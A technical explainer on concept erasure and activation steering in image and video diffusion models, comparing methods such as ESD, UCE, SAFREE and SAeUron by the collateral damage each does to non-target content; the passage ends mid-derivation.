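# Side effects of concept removal and steering in image and video generation models

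## What is concept removal, and what counts as a side effect?

Concept removal means changing an image or video generator so that it no longer depicts a chosen target concept, such as nudity, a company's logo, an artist's style or a real person's face. Everything else that the model should still be able to draw is non-target. Concept erasure changes the model, or the way developers run it, so that the target stops appearing. Activation steering changes the numbers inside the network while it generates, usually by shifting them along a direction that researchers have linked to the concept. Both methods can also damage non-target content, which is a side effect.

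Most of the research is on diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, Flux and the main open video generators. How these models generate images explains much of how an intervention can go wrong.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Engineers train its neural network by adding a known amount of noise to an image and having the network predict that noise. At each step of generation, the network predicts the noise in the current image, and part of that noise is subtracted. The sample code for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev*, a recent image model with downloadable weights, runs 50 of these steps.

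Denoising full-size images is slow, so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, denoised compressed versions instead. An encoder shrinks each training image to a small grid of numbers, called the latent. The model denoises latents, and a decoder turns the finished latent into an image. Stable Diffusion uses this design, and much of the evidence on concept removal in images comes from its version 1.4, which was released in 2022 and is now old.

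The prompt comes in through a text encoder, which turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector. The denoising network reads these vectors in its cross-attention layers. Each position in the latent image supplies a query vector, and each token supplies a key and a value. The layer compares the query with every key, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted mix of values to that position:

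Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here d is the length of the vectors. The weights form a map for each word, showing where in the picture that word has influence. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, plotted these maps for Google's Imagen model and found that the map for "bear" lay over the bear. They also found that the picture's structure settles in the early steps, and that copying the maps from one generation into another copies the layout too. An edit to these layers can therefore rearrange a picture as well as remove something from it.

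One more piece of machinery matters. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to predict noise both with and without a condition such as a class label or a prompt, by dropping the condition at random during training. At each generation step the network then runs twice, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two results:

guided prediction = unprompted + s × (prompted − unprompted)

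At s = 1, this is just the prompted prediction. A higher s makes the picture follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety. In a toy example with three classes, Ho and Salimans showed that stronger guidance pushes each class away from the others and squeezes it into a smaller region. Several removal methods use the same arithmetic with the sign reversed to push the picture away from the target concept.

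### Transformers and video

The denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a U-Net, built mainly from convolutions, and the text enters at its cross-attention layers. Many newer models instead use a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into patches, treats each patch as a token, and often sends image and word tokens through the same attention layers. In HunyuanVideo, an open video model, video and text tokens each attend to tokens of both kinds, as *FOMO* (Rudnik, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes. A method designed to edit a U-Net's cross-attention layers has no exact counterpart to edit in such a model.

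Many of the newer models also use flow matching, which trains the network to predict the direction from noise towards an image. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that erasure methods made for earlier models often fail to carry over to Stable Diffusion 3, Flux and Open-Sora, and *Mosaic* (2026) describes erasure for this newer generation as largely underexplored. Results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 indicate what can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens in a current model.

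A video model denoises the frames of a clip together. *VideoEraser* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that U-Net systems such as AnimateDiff and LaVie take an existing image model and add layers that connect the frames. One example is temporal attention, which lets a position in one frame use information from other frames. Transformer models such as CogVideoX handle space and time within one network. In both designs, information passes between frames, which gives the clip temporal coherence. For example, the same person stays in the same room, and a movement continues from one frame to the next.

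In video, an intervention at one moment can also affect other moments of the clip. Rudnik and colleagues warn that even a subtle change during generation can spread over time and end in an entirely different scene. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models*, write that an intervention that is too broad can remove the subject, distort the scene or break continuity, while one that is too weak may leave the target in a few frames, which can be enough to make the whole clip a failure.

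### Why developers remove concepts after training

Stable Diffusion's developers tried two remedies that are more obvious than concept removal. They shipped the first version with a filter that censored explicit images, but *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) recounts that users could easily switch it off because the code and weights were public. For version 2.0, the developers filtered explicit images out of the training data, and training took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues then ran old and new versions on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a benchmark of prompts for inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and in 417, more than half as many, from version 2.0. Users also reported that picture quality had suffered, so filtering the training data may have side effects of its own.

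Blocking words in the prompt is not enough to keep a concept out either, because the concept can still come in through an alias, a paraphrase or a style, as Chen and Feng point out.

Changing a finished model requires comparatively little computation. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method proposed by Gandikota and colleagues, takes 1,000 small training steps and needs no images, only a short description of the target. Because ESD changes the model's weights, a user who downloads the model cannot simply turn the change off, whereas they could leave out an intervention that acts only during generation. However, Xu and colleagues cite later attacks in which specially written prompts brought erased concepts back.

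Developers now combine these measures. Black Forest Labs, the company behind Flux, filters its pre-training data. Black Forest Labs (2026) also credits its targeted post-training mitigations with cutting vulnerabilities by 77 to 98% before release, and says that moderation at deployment can address most or all of the remaining vulnerabilities for non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Those percentages don't measure what else the mitigations changed besides blocking harms. The law now also encourages such measures. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), the EU has prohibited AI-generated material of both types since 2 December 2026.

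### Two kinds of side effect

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, define the goal of erasure as ensuring that when a prompt contains the concept to erase, the output is not an image typical of that concept. This goal places no condition on other content, so a model that produced only black images would meet it perfectly, as Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasure or Erosion?*. Erasure therefore needs a second requirement, usually called retention, which is that the altered model should still draw non-target content well. A model can fail at retention on two kinds of prompt.

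**Harm on unrelated prompts.** Komaei Koma and colleagues tested versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which various published methods had removed nudity. They used a prompt unrelated to nudity, "a green banana and a brown dog". Several of the altered models left out an object or gave it the wrong attributes, while the unaltered base model kept the structure intact.

Some non-target content is much more closely related to the target than a banana is. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) observe in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* that precise erasure often damages concepts related in meaning to the one removed. To test the most closely related content, Komaei Koma and colleagues also used neutralised prompts, which are unsafe prompts with only the target removed, so that "a naked man" becomes "a man". If an altered model can no longer draw the man, the method has removed non-target content along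 with the nudity.

**Harm to the rest of the scene.** This side effect can occur when the prompt does contain the target, as in "a naked man in front of a mirror". Even if nudity isn't allowed, the user has still asked for a man in front of a mirror. A nudity detector would pass a picture of a clothed man in front of a mirror, but it would also pass an empty room or a mountain landscape, which would keep almost nothing else the user asked for. Chen and Feng therefore count how many of the frames that showed a person before the intervention still show one afterwards, because a method could otherwise succeed at removing nudity by removing people.

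Rudnik and colleagues give the example of a video prompt, "a naked woman dancing by the waterfall", where removing the nudity should leave the dance and the waterfall. They adapted ESD to HunyuanVideo and tested it on four sets of nudity prompts. The share of unsafe videos fell from 53% to 1.8%, but the similarity between the new videos and the base model's videos was only 0.20, on a scale where 1 means no change. They interpret this to mean that ESD often removes nudity by generating a different scene altogether.

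A method can do fairly well on one sort of prompt and badly on another. Rudnik and colleagues also measured similarity on 946 general prompts, using models from which they had removed nudity. T2VUnlearning, an earlier method that fine-tunes the video model, scored 0.72, and their own method, FOMO, scored 0.74. On the nudity prompts, T2VUnlearning scored 0.39 and FOMO scored 0.65. A developer who tested only general prompts would have seen hardly any difference between the two methods. ESD did poorly on both sorts of prompt, scoring 0.30 on the general ones even though they required no change.

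### Comparing the picture with its twin

All these similarity scores depend on paired generation, which means running the base model and the altered model on the same prompt with the same random seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. Hertz and colleagues note that two seeds produce drastically different pictures even for one prompt, so with different seeds a tester could not separate the effect of the intervention from the effect of the seed. When the seed, the number of steps and the guidance scale are all fixed, any difference between the two pictures comes from the intervention.

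Comparing against the base picture also helps avoid blaming the intervention for faults the model already had. A missing dog counts as a side effect only if the base model could draw the dog. Even unmodified, Stable Diffusion 1.4 is weak at combining objects. Komaei Koma and colleagues found that it scored only 0.35 on the two-object prompts of GenEval, a standard test of whether a picture matches its prompt.

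However, a difference between the two pictures is not necessarily damage, because a small change can alter a picture greatly without making it worse. When Hertz and colleagues kept the seed fixed and changed "lemon cake" to other kinds of cake, the new pictures had a completely different structure. Adding "white" to "dog" often changed the dog's shape. The results were still good pictures of cakes and dogs. Similarly, an altered model may put the man on the left of the mirror instead of the right and still give the user everything they asked for.

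Because of this sensitivity, a tester can't use the base model's output for the neutralised prompt, "a man in front of a mirror", as the correct reference picture, even with the original seed. The change of wording can rearrange the scene by itself. There is no single correct safe picture, so the tester has to decide which parts of the original prompt are still legitimate and check whether the output contains them.

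Sometimes the rest of the scene should change too, and what should replace a removed concept is a separate question. Rudnik and colleagues describe a prompt in which a crowd and police officers surround a dead body. After the removal, the body is gone and the people no longer look towards where it lay. Leaving the crowd staring at empty ground would have scored higher on similarity but made less sense. In another example, a masked burglar breaks into a house. In the altered video, a woman who was not in the original greets him as he enters, which turns the break-in into a visit.

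Some of ESD's low similarity is unavoidable, because clothing a naked figure changes the picture under any method. A fairer test of damage is to compare methods that remove the same amount of nudity, and Rudnik and colleagues' results allow one such comparison. On one of their four prompt sets, ESD and a version of FOMO without its scene-preserving component both cut the unsafe share from 80% to 4%. ESD's similarity to the base videos was 0.24, while the FOMO version's was 0.54. On those prompts, at least, removing the nudity did not require losing most of the scene.

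## How do the methods suppress a concept?

How much of a scene survives depends partly on what a method changes inside the model and whether it protects the rest. Kim and Qi sort concept erasure methods into three groups. Fine-tuning retrains some of the model's weights, closed-form editing calculates new weights directly, and inference-time methods leave the weights alone and intervene while the model generates. Activation steering and sparse autoencoders also work at generation time, but they change the network's intermediate values instead of the prompt or the predicted noise. Researchers developed most of the founding methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 or the similar version 1.5, and later work has applied the same ideas to newer models.

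### Fine-tuning

ESD trains a copy of the model to predict noise that leads away from the target concept. Gandikota and colleagues derive it from a statement about probabilities. They want the edited model to generate an image x with probability

P_new(x) ∝ P_base(x) / P_base(c | x)^η

where c is the target, P_base(c | x) is the probability, according to the base model, that image x shows c, and η sets the strength. The more an image looks like the target, the rarer it should become. Translated into predicted noise, this gives

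new prediction for the target = unprompted − η × (prompted with the target − unprompted)

which is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed. At each training step, the model under training generates a partly denoised image from the target prompt. A frozen copy of the base model then predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the target prompt and once with no prompt. The training code combines the two predictions as in the formula, and adjusts the weights so that the new model's prediction for the target prompt moves towards the result. For example, if the frozen copy predicts 0.2 for one number in the latent without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the new model learns to predict −0.1 at η = 1.

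ESD's loss contains only the target prompt, so it doesn't penalise changes to the outputs for other prompts, which pass through the same weights. *CRCE* (2025) describes this as ESD's key limitation. The formula also moves the model away from the target without providing a replacement. According to *All but One* (2023), ESD tends to map the target to completely unrelated concepts, and it also breaks the spatial and semantic consistency of concepts unrelated to the target. The missing replacement may be one reason ESD so often produced a different scene on HunyuanVideo.

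The damage also depends on which weights ESD trains. Gandikota and colleagues observed that cross-attention layers contribute to the picture of a car when the word "car" is in the prompt, whereas other layers contribute even without the word. They therefore offer two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and suits targets that a user has to name, such as an artist. ESD-u trains the other layers and suits nudity, which can appear in response to prompts that never mention it. ESD-u's wider reach also causes more damage. When they erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-u also removed aspects of it from pictures in many other artists' styles, while ESD-x left those styles almost unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) likewise reports that ESD-u can significantly degrade the remaining concepts.

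Raising η similarly damages unrelated concepts. Gandikota and colleagues removed nudity with ESD-u at three strengths, then generated 1,000 images of each of ten ordinary classes, such as golf balls and chain saws, with each model. At η = 1, ESD-u erased 83% of nudity cases, and an image classifier's accuracy on the objects fell by 7%. At η = 3 the figures were 88% and 14%, and at η = 10 they were 92% and 34%. Raising η from 1 to 10 therefore erased nine percentage points more nudity but did almost five times as much damage to the other objects.

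ESD can also leave much of the target concept intact while doing this damage. Erasing "church" sometimes removed little more than the crosses, and erasing "parachute" removed the ribs of the canopy but left the rest of the parachute.

A method's strength also depends on its training settings. Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) used 200 steps at a rate ten times higher. Two papers that report results for ESD may therefore have tested quite different models.

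**Choosing a replacement.** Other fine-tuning methods give the model something specific to draw instead of the target. Kim and Qi write the general objective as

minimise ‖Φ_new(z, c_erase) − Φ_base(z, c_replace)‖²

where Φ is the network's noise prediction for a noisy latent z. For example, the new model learns to respond to "Van Gogh" as the base model would respond to "artist". How well the rest of the scene survives then depends partly on how well the replacement suits the prompt.

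SalUn and EraseDiff also replace the target with something else, and they suppress the target more strongly than ESD does. SalUn uses gradients to find the weights that most influence the target, and retrains only those. Kim and Qi describe its aim as maximising forgetting while minimising unintended side effects. Leaving most weights alone limits the change to the model, but the weights that influence the target may also influence other content. *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that EraseDiff splits training into two nested problems, an inner one that erases the target and an outer one that preserves the model's general performance. The outer problem gives EraseDiff an explicit goal for non-target content, which ESD lacks.

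**Training against attacks.** Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, trained the model to resist adversarial prompts, which are written to bring an erased concept back. Their method, AdvUnlearn, repeatedly searches for a small change to the target prompt that makes the edited model draw the target again, then applies ESD's loss to the changed prompt instead of the original.

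In its simplest form, this made the model safer but worse at drawing. The success rate of attacks fell from 73% for ordinary ESD to 43%. Meanwhile FID, a distance between the statistics of generated images and those of a reference set, rose from 18.18 to 26.48, with the base model at 16.7. A higher FID means that the pictures look less like the reference pictures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ESD concentrates on removing the target and lacks any means of preserving quality when adversarial training adds more pressure. They therefore added a second term:

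loss = ESD loss on the adversarial prompt + γ × (new prediction − base prediction)²

The squared difference is an average over a separate set of harmless prompts, and γ sets its weight. This term keeps the new model close to the base model on those prompts, but it offers less assurance that the two stay close on content unlike anything in the set.

Zhang and colleagues also found that AdvUnlearn works better on the text encoder than on the U-Net. Every prompt passes through the text encoder, so damage there can affect any picture. They show that different diffusion models can share one altered encoder, and any side effects would presumably carry over to those models.

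Recent fine-tuning methods target newer models. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes how the ESD arithmetic works in a flow-matching model, where it applies to the predicted direction of movement, or velocity, instead of to noise. Fan and colleagues train small add-on weights for Flux-style and video models, with erasure and preservation as two objectives for the optimiser to balance. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure as optimising a reward. These methods change the training considerably, but they still alter weights that every prompt uses.

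### Closed-form weight edits

Fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of small steps. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced them with a single calculation. Their method, UCE, edits the cross-attention layers, where one matrix turns each token's embedding into its key and another turns it into its value. For each of these matrices, UCE looks for a new version W that minimises

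Σ over c in E of ‖W c − W_old c*‖² + Σ over c in P of ‖W c − W_old c‖²

E is the list of embeddings to erase, and c* is the destination for each of them. For an artist's name the destination might be "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt. The first sum makes the erased word produce the keys and values of its destination. P is a list of embeddings to preserve, and the second sum keeps their keys and values as they were. This is a least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution:

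W = W_old (Σ_E c* cᵀ + Σ_P c cᵀ) (Σ_E c cᵀ + Σ_P c cᵀ)⁻¹

The whole edit takes less than a minute.

Because the new matrix handles every word, an edit can also shift words whose embeddings overlap with the erased one. TIME, which UCE builds on, penalizes all changes to the matrix equally. Gandikota and colleagues warn that with this general penalty, editing "doctor" towards women might also affect "teacher". UCE lets the developer protect "teacher" by adding it to a preserve list, but the developer has to anticipate that it needs protection.

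When erasing a single object, UCE even without a preserve list did much less damage to other objects than ESD-u. After UCE erased French horns from Stable Diffusion, a classifier recognised 77.0% of the model's pictures of nine other object classes, compared with 75.8% for the base model and 49.4% for ESD-u.

Erasing many concepts at once is harder. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and put the rest on the preserve list. They then generated pictures from 30,000 everyday captions in the COCO dataset.

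| Artists erased | FID (lower is better) | Difference from the base model's picture (LPIPS) | Match to the caption (CLIP score, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.49 | – | 31.32 |
| 1 | 14.37 | 0.05 | 31.35 |
| 50 | 15.10 | 0.22 | 31.22 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 0.30 | 30.08 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 0.44 | 21.06 |

At 50 erasures, CLIP and FID scores had hardly changed, but the pictures already differed noticeably from the base model's for the same prompts and seeds. At 500 erasures, the model could no longer draw everyday scenes properly, although UCE was explicitly protecting the other 500 artists.

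The choice of destination can also remove more of the scene than the erased concept. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave a UCE-edited model the prompt "nudity" and got landscapes and other unrelated images. They attribute this to UCE having aligned the word with empty text, which doesn't specify a person.

**Repeating the edit.** Gong and colleagues also showed that a model edited with UCE can still generate the target concept. They solved for an embedding c′ that has almost the same effect in the edited model as c, the embedding of "nudity", had in the base model (W_new c′ ≈ W_old c). When they fed c′ into the edited model, it generated nudity again. Their method, RECE, finds such an embedding, erases it with another UCE edit, and repeats the process. Three rounds for nudity take about three seconds.

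Each round erases something other than the original word, which creates another opportunity for damage. When Gong and colleagues erased the derived embeddings directly, the model struggled to draw unrelated concepts. They proved that if c′ is zero, the new edit does not change how the model handles an unrelated concept, and so they added a penalty that keeps c′ small:

minimise Σ ‖W_new c′ − W_old c‖² + β‖c′‖²

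The sum is over the cross-attention matrices, and β is the weight of the penalty. A larger β protects the rest of the model but makes c′ a less exact substitute for the target.

The penalty reduced the damage from repeating the edit but did not eliminate it. On the I2P prompts, a detector counted 646 exposed body parts in the base model's pictures, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. On everyday captions, the FID between the edited and base models' pictures rose from 1.82 with UCE to 2.82 with RECE.

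Later closed-form methods try to erase more concepts at once or make the edit smaller. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE trains a small adapter for each concept and merges the adapters in a closed-form step, which lets it erase up to 100 concepts at once. The same paper reports that UCE works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, but MACE does not work on models that generate images token by token instead of by denoising. *Empty SPACE* (2026) keeps UCE's combination of erased, destination and preserved concepts, but solves the problem iteratively to obtain a sparse matrix, in which most entries are zero.

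### Guidance and prompt embeddings

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, left the weights alone and added a correction to classifier-free guidance at each denoising step:

guided prediction = unprompted + s × (prompted − unprompted − safety term)

safety term = μ × (unsafe − unprompted)

"Unsafe" here means the model's noise prediction for a text that lists unwanted content. The default list covers nudity, hate and violence, but also suffering, blood, theft and weapons, which appear in legitimate pictures of battles, hospitals or crime scenes.

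The factor μ determines where the correction applies. Safe Latent Diffusion calculates it separately for each number in the latent. Where the prompted prediction exceeds the unsafe prediction by at least a threshold, μ is zero and the number doesn't change. Elsewhere, μ grows with the gap between the two predictions, up to a limit of 1. Because the method compares individual numbers rather than the meanings of the two texts, the difference can fall below the threshold for some numbers even on a harmless prompt, and those numbers change.

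A picture's structure settles early, so Schramowski and colleagues tried to keep the composition intact by adding a warm-up period during which the safety term has no effect. A long warm-up restricts the correction to fine details, but it also gives unwanted content time to form. A momentum term speeds up the correction where it keeps pushing a number in the same direction.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* reports no adverse effect on overall image quality, but later measurements show a decline. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on everyday COCO captions and measured an FID of 16.71 for the base model (lower is better). With Safe Latent Diffusion, the FID rose to 21.17 at medium strength, 24.40 at strong and 28.75 at maximum. The captions contained nothing to remove, so the increase reflects changes to non-target content.

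**Editing the prompt.** SAFREE acts earlier, on the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, avoid simply deleting unsafe words because this makes the prompt less coherent and can lower image quality. They put the embeddings of unsafe phrases into a matrix C, whose columns span an unsafe subspace. The matrix

P = C (CᵀC)⁻¹ Cᵀ

projects any embedding onto that subspace, and subtracting the projection leaves only the part at right angles to it.

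To find which words to change, SAFREE leaves out one token at a time, averages the embeddings of the others, and measures how far the average lies from the unsafe subspace. If leaving out a token increases this distance, the token was pulling the prompt towards the subspace. SAFREE flags the token if the distance is more than 1% above the mean distance for the other tokens. It then replaces the flagged embedding with

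safe embedding = P_prompt (I − P) × original embedding

Here I is the identity matrix, so (I − P) removes the unsafe part. P_prompt then projects the result back into the space that the prompt's embeddings span, which should help preserve the rest of the prompt's meaning. All other tokens keep their original embeddings.

SAFREE uses the edited prompt for 10 × sigmoid(1 − similarity) denoising steps, where similarity is the cosine between the original and projected embeddings. The result is always between about five and nine steps. SAFREE also weakens some features of the latent that relate to the flagged content.

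SAFREE compares each token with the others in the same prompt, so whether it flags a word depends partly on the surrounding words, and it can flag a word in a harmless prompt. Consistent with this, Kim and Ghadiyaram found that SAFREE raised FID from 16.71 to 19.32 and lowered the CLIP score from 31.3 to 30.1 on the COCO captions.

SAFREE needs no retraining for a new model, and Yoon and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 3 and to the video models ZeroScope and CogVideoX. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) proposes another form of training-free safety guidance. *FlowErase-OPD* describes DVE, which brings the idea to flow-matching models by treating a concept as a directional component of the predicted velocity.

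### Activation steering

Activation steering changes the activations, the vectors that pass between the network's layers. To build a steering vector, a researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the target concept, such as "a naked man on a beach" and "a man on a beach", and records the model's activations for both sets at a chosen layer. The steering vector is the average activation for the prompts with the concept minus the average for the prompts without it.

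Careful pairing matters because the average includes every consistent difference between the two sets. If the prompts with nudity are all set on a beach and the others in offices, the vector will partly represent beaches. Removing nudity would then also disrupt how the model generates beaches.

Let r be the steering vector scaled to length 1, x an activation, and λ the steering strength. The simplest way to suppress the target is to subtract the same vector everywhere:

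x_new = x − λr

The alternative is to remove only the part of the activation that lies along r:

x_new = x − λ⟨x, r⟩r

The inner product ⟨x, r⟩ measures how much of x points along r. At λ = 1, projection removes that part completely. SAFREE's projection is the same operation on prompt embeddings if its unsafe subspace has only one direction.

Subtracting a fixed vector changes the activations by the same amount for every prompt, whether or not the concept is present, while the change made by projection depends on how much of the concept is there. Suppose that activations have only two numbers and that r is (1, 0). A picture with the target concept might have x = (3, 4). Subtracting 3r gives (0, 4), and so does projection at λ = 1. A picture without the concept might have x = (0, 4). Projection leaves this unchanged, but subtracting 3r gives (−3, 4), which is as far from neutral as the first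 picture was, in the opposite direction.

Projection does less damage, but it still affects non-target content. Activations for that content rarely have a component of exactly zero along r, and projection removes that component too. For example, the activations for a clothed man may have a component along the direction for nudity. With λ above 1, projection overshoots and reverses the component's sign.

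In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) gave a diffusion model an empty prompt and added a fixed vector linked to an artistic style at each denoising step. The resulting images visibly took on that style, which shows how much content such a vector can carry. Suppressing a concept uses the same arithmetic with the opposite sign.

Learning a direction from images can take a lot of data. According to Kim and Ghadiyaram, the earlier method SDID needs 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images for each unsafe concept. In their tests, it also affected images generated from harmless prompts, with an FID of 22.16 on COCO captions. Newer methods for video, such as low-rank refusal vectors and optimal-control steering, build on the same basic operations.

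### Sparse autoencoders

A steering vector lumps together everything that separates two sets of prompts. A sparse autoencoder tries to split an activation into smaller parts first, so that a developer can change one and leave the others. It is a small network with an encoder and a decoder:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder turns the activation x into a long list of features, z. TopK keeps only the few largest and sets the others to zero. The decoder builds x̂, an approximate copy of x, from the features that remain. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a rabbit's ears or a brick texture.

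SAeUron, the method of Cywiński and Deja, uses two such autoencoders, one for objects and one for styles. Each works on the output of a single cross-attention block in Stable Diffusion 1.5. It expands vectors of 1,280 numbers into 20,480 features, of which about 32 are active at a time. To find the features tied to a target, SAeUron scores each feature by its share of the total activation on pictures with the target, minus its share on pictures without the target. Very few features score highly. Removing a style involves one feature at each step, and removing an object about two on average.

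During generation, SAeUron changes a selected feature only where it is more active than its average across a validation set. The new value is

new feature = m × (average activation on pictures of the target) × old feature

where the multiplier m is negative. It is −1 for all styles and ranges from −1 for flames to −30 for cats. A multiplier of zero would simply switch the feature off. A negative one pushes the activation to the opposite side, so SAeUron can overshoot in the same way as reversed guidance does.

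**Reconstruction error.** The autoencoder's copy is not exact, which could change pictures even if nobody touched a feature. Cywiński and Deja report that their autoencoders leave 18% of the variance in the object block unexplained, and 20% in the style block. If the image model received the copy in place of the original, it would lose that part of the activation on every prompt. SAeUron avoids this by adding the missing part back, which is equivalent to

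x_new = x + W_dec(z_edited − z)

When SAeUron changes no feature, z_edited equals z and the activation is unchanged, so the error doesn't harm non-target content. However, any trace of the target in the unexplained part also passes through unedited. The percentages describe activations, so they don't measure how much visible damage the error would cause in a method that didn't correct for it.

SAeUron can still disturb other content if the selected feature responds to more than the target. Cywiński and Deja trained an autoencoder on 25 of 50 styles and then used it to remove styles one at a time. For styles used in training, SAeUron removed the style in almost 100% of pictures, and a classifier still recognised 99% of pictures in other styles. For styles left out of training, removal succeeded in only 51% of pictures, and recognition of other styles fell to 67%. Without a feature specific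 to the target, SAeUron probably suppressed features that other styles also used.

SAeUron has no destination like UCE's. Cywiński and Deja note that when it removes an object, no other object takes its place.

**Steering with features.** Kim and Ghadiyaram use a sparse autoencoder differently. Their method, Concept Steerers, works on the text encoder, and does not scale down features of the user's prompt. Instead, it encodes a separate text that describes the target, such as a list of words for nudity, and adds the decoded result to the prompt's embedding:

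x_new = x + W_dec(λ × encode(target text))

A negative λ suppresses the target. The user's prompt never passes through the autoencoder, so reconstruction error does not affect it. But the added vector depends only on the target text, so despite its sparse features, Concept Steerers behaves like steering with a fixed vector. It applies the same shift to a prompt for a teapot as to a prompt for a nude.

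At λ = −0.1, 2.59% of pictures from the I2P prompts still contained nudity, compared with 17.8% for the base model. At λ = −0.5, the share fell to 0.36%, but FID on the COCO captions was 18.67, against 16.71 for the base model. The CLIP score fell only from 31.3 to 30.8. Kim and Ghadiyaram also asked 22 people to compare steered pictures with safe pictures from the base model, and they preferred each kind about equally often (44.7% and 44.9%). The question was only about visual quality, so a steered picture could do well even if it had lost an object from the prompt. Kim and Ghadiyaram acknowledge that higher strengths sometimes affect the consistency of objects. For example, when they steered a picture of a tree and a bench towards winter, the style of the bench changed too.

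### The families compared

A method can run on a prompt without changing its picture much, which matters for side effects. Safe Latent Diffusion, projection and SAeUron all run on every prompt, but how much they change the picture depends on how strongly they detect the concept. Developers can add an explicit gate that determines when to intervene, as *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* does.

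| Family | What it alters | When it acts | Does it act on every prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (ESD, SalUn, EraseDiff, AdvUnlearn) | Weights of the denoising network, or of the text encoder in AdvUnlearn | Once, before use | Yes, every prompt uses the new weights |
| Closed-form edits (UCE, RECE) | Key and value matrices in cross-attention | Once, before use | Yes, but mainly on words that overlap with the erased ones |
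| Guidance (Safe Latent Diffusion) | Predicted noise | At each step after the warm-up | Runs on all; changes only numbers below the threshold |
| Prompt-embedding projection (SAFREE) | Embeddings of flagged tokens, and some latent features | During about five to nine steps | Checks all; edits a prompt only if it flags a token |
| Steering with a fixed vector (including Concept Steerers) | Activations in the denoising network or text encoder | During each generation | Yes, with the same shift every time |
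| Steering by projection | The part of an activation along one direction | During each generation | Runs on all; the change depends on the size of that part |
| Feature scaling (SAeUron) | A few features in one cross-attention block | At each denoising step | Runs on all; changes only features that are unusually active |

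## Why does removing one concept disturb others?

Pictures of naked and clothed women have a lot in common, so a model represents them with many of the same activations. Researchers call this overlap between concepts entanglement. An edit that suppresses pictures of naked women can therefore also weaken pictures of clothed women. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, report that removing nudity can suppress the concept of a person.

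### Where the overlap comes from

Concepts overlap partly because all prompts use the same weights. *LURE* (2026) presents a theorem that, because of this sharing, the gradients of two different concepts (the directions in which training adjusts the weights) are not at right angles.

Similar concepts also share visual content. Upman and colleagues give the examples of cartoon characters' shapes and textures, painters' colours and brushstrokes, and the general structure of faces. A direction computed for Bruce Lee includes some features common to all faces, so removing the whole direction affects other people's faces too.

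Context also links concepts. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, point out that a prompt about a jockey at a racetrack can produce a horse without using the word "horse". They also found overlap between concepts in the text encoders of SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model from 2023, for nine of ten concepts tested, but for none of five in Flux's T5 encoder. Erasing objects from Flux with ESD still damaged related objects far more than unrelated ones, so the overlap need not come from the text encoder and may arise in the denoising network.

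### A worked example

Suppose a model represents "woman" by a direction w and nudity by a direction r, both of length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.4. If they were at right angles, it would be 0.

Let the activation for a clothed woman be 10w. Its inner product with r is 10 × 0.4 = 4, so projection at λ = 1 subtracts 4r. But r points partly along w, so this also takes away 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 of the woman and leaves 8.4. Higher steering strengths take more:

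| λ | Result | Part along w | Part along r | Length | Angle from w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10w | 10 | 4 | 10 | 0° |
| 1 | 10w − 4r | 8.4 | 0 | 9.2 | 24° |
| 2 | 10w − 8r | 6.8 | −4 | 10 | 47° |
| 3 | 10w − 12r | 5.2 | −8 | 12.2 | 65° |

At λ = 3, the vector is longer than it was originally, and most of it no longer represents a woman. The change in direction probably matters more than the change in length. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a small experiment in which halving the cross-attention weights barely affected pictures of a cat, while rotating the weights slightly clearly changed the pictures.

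The remedy is to split r into the part it shares with w and the part at right angles to w:

r = 0.4w + r⊥

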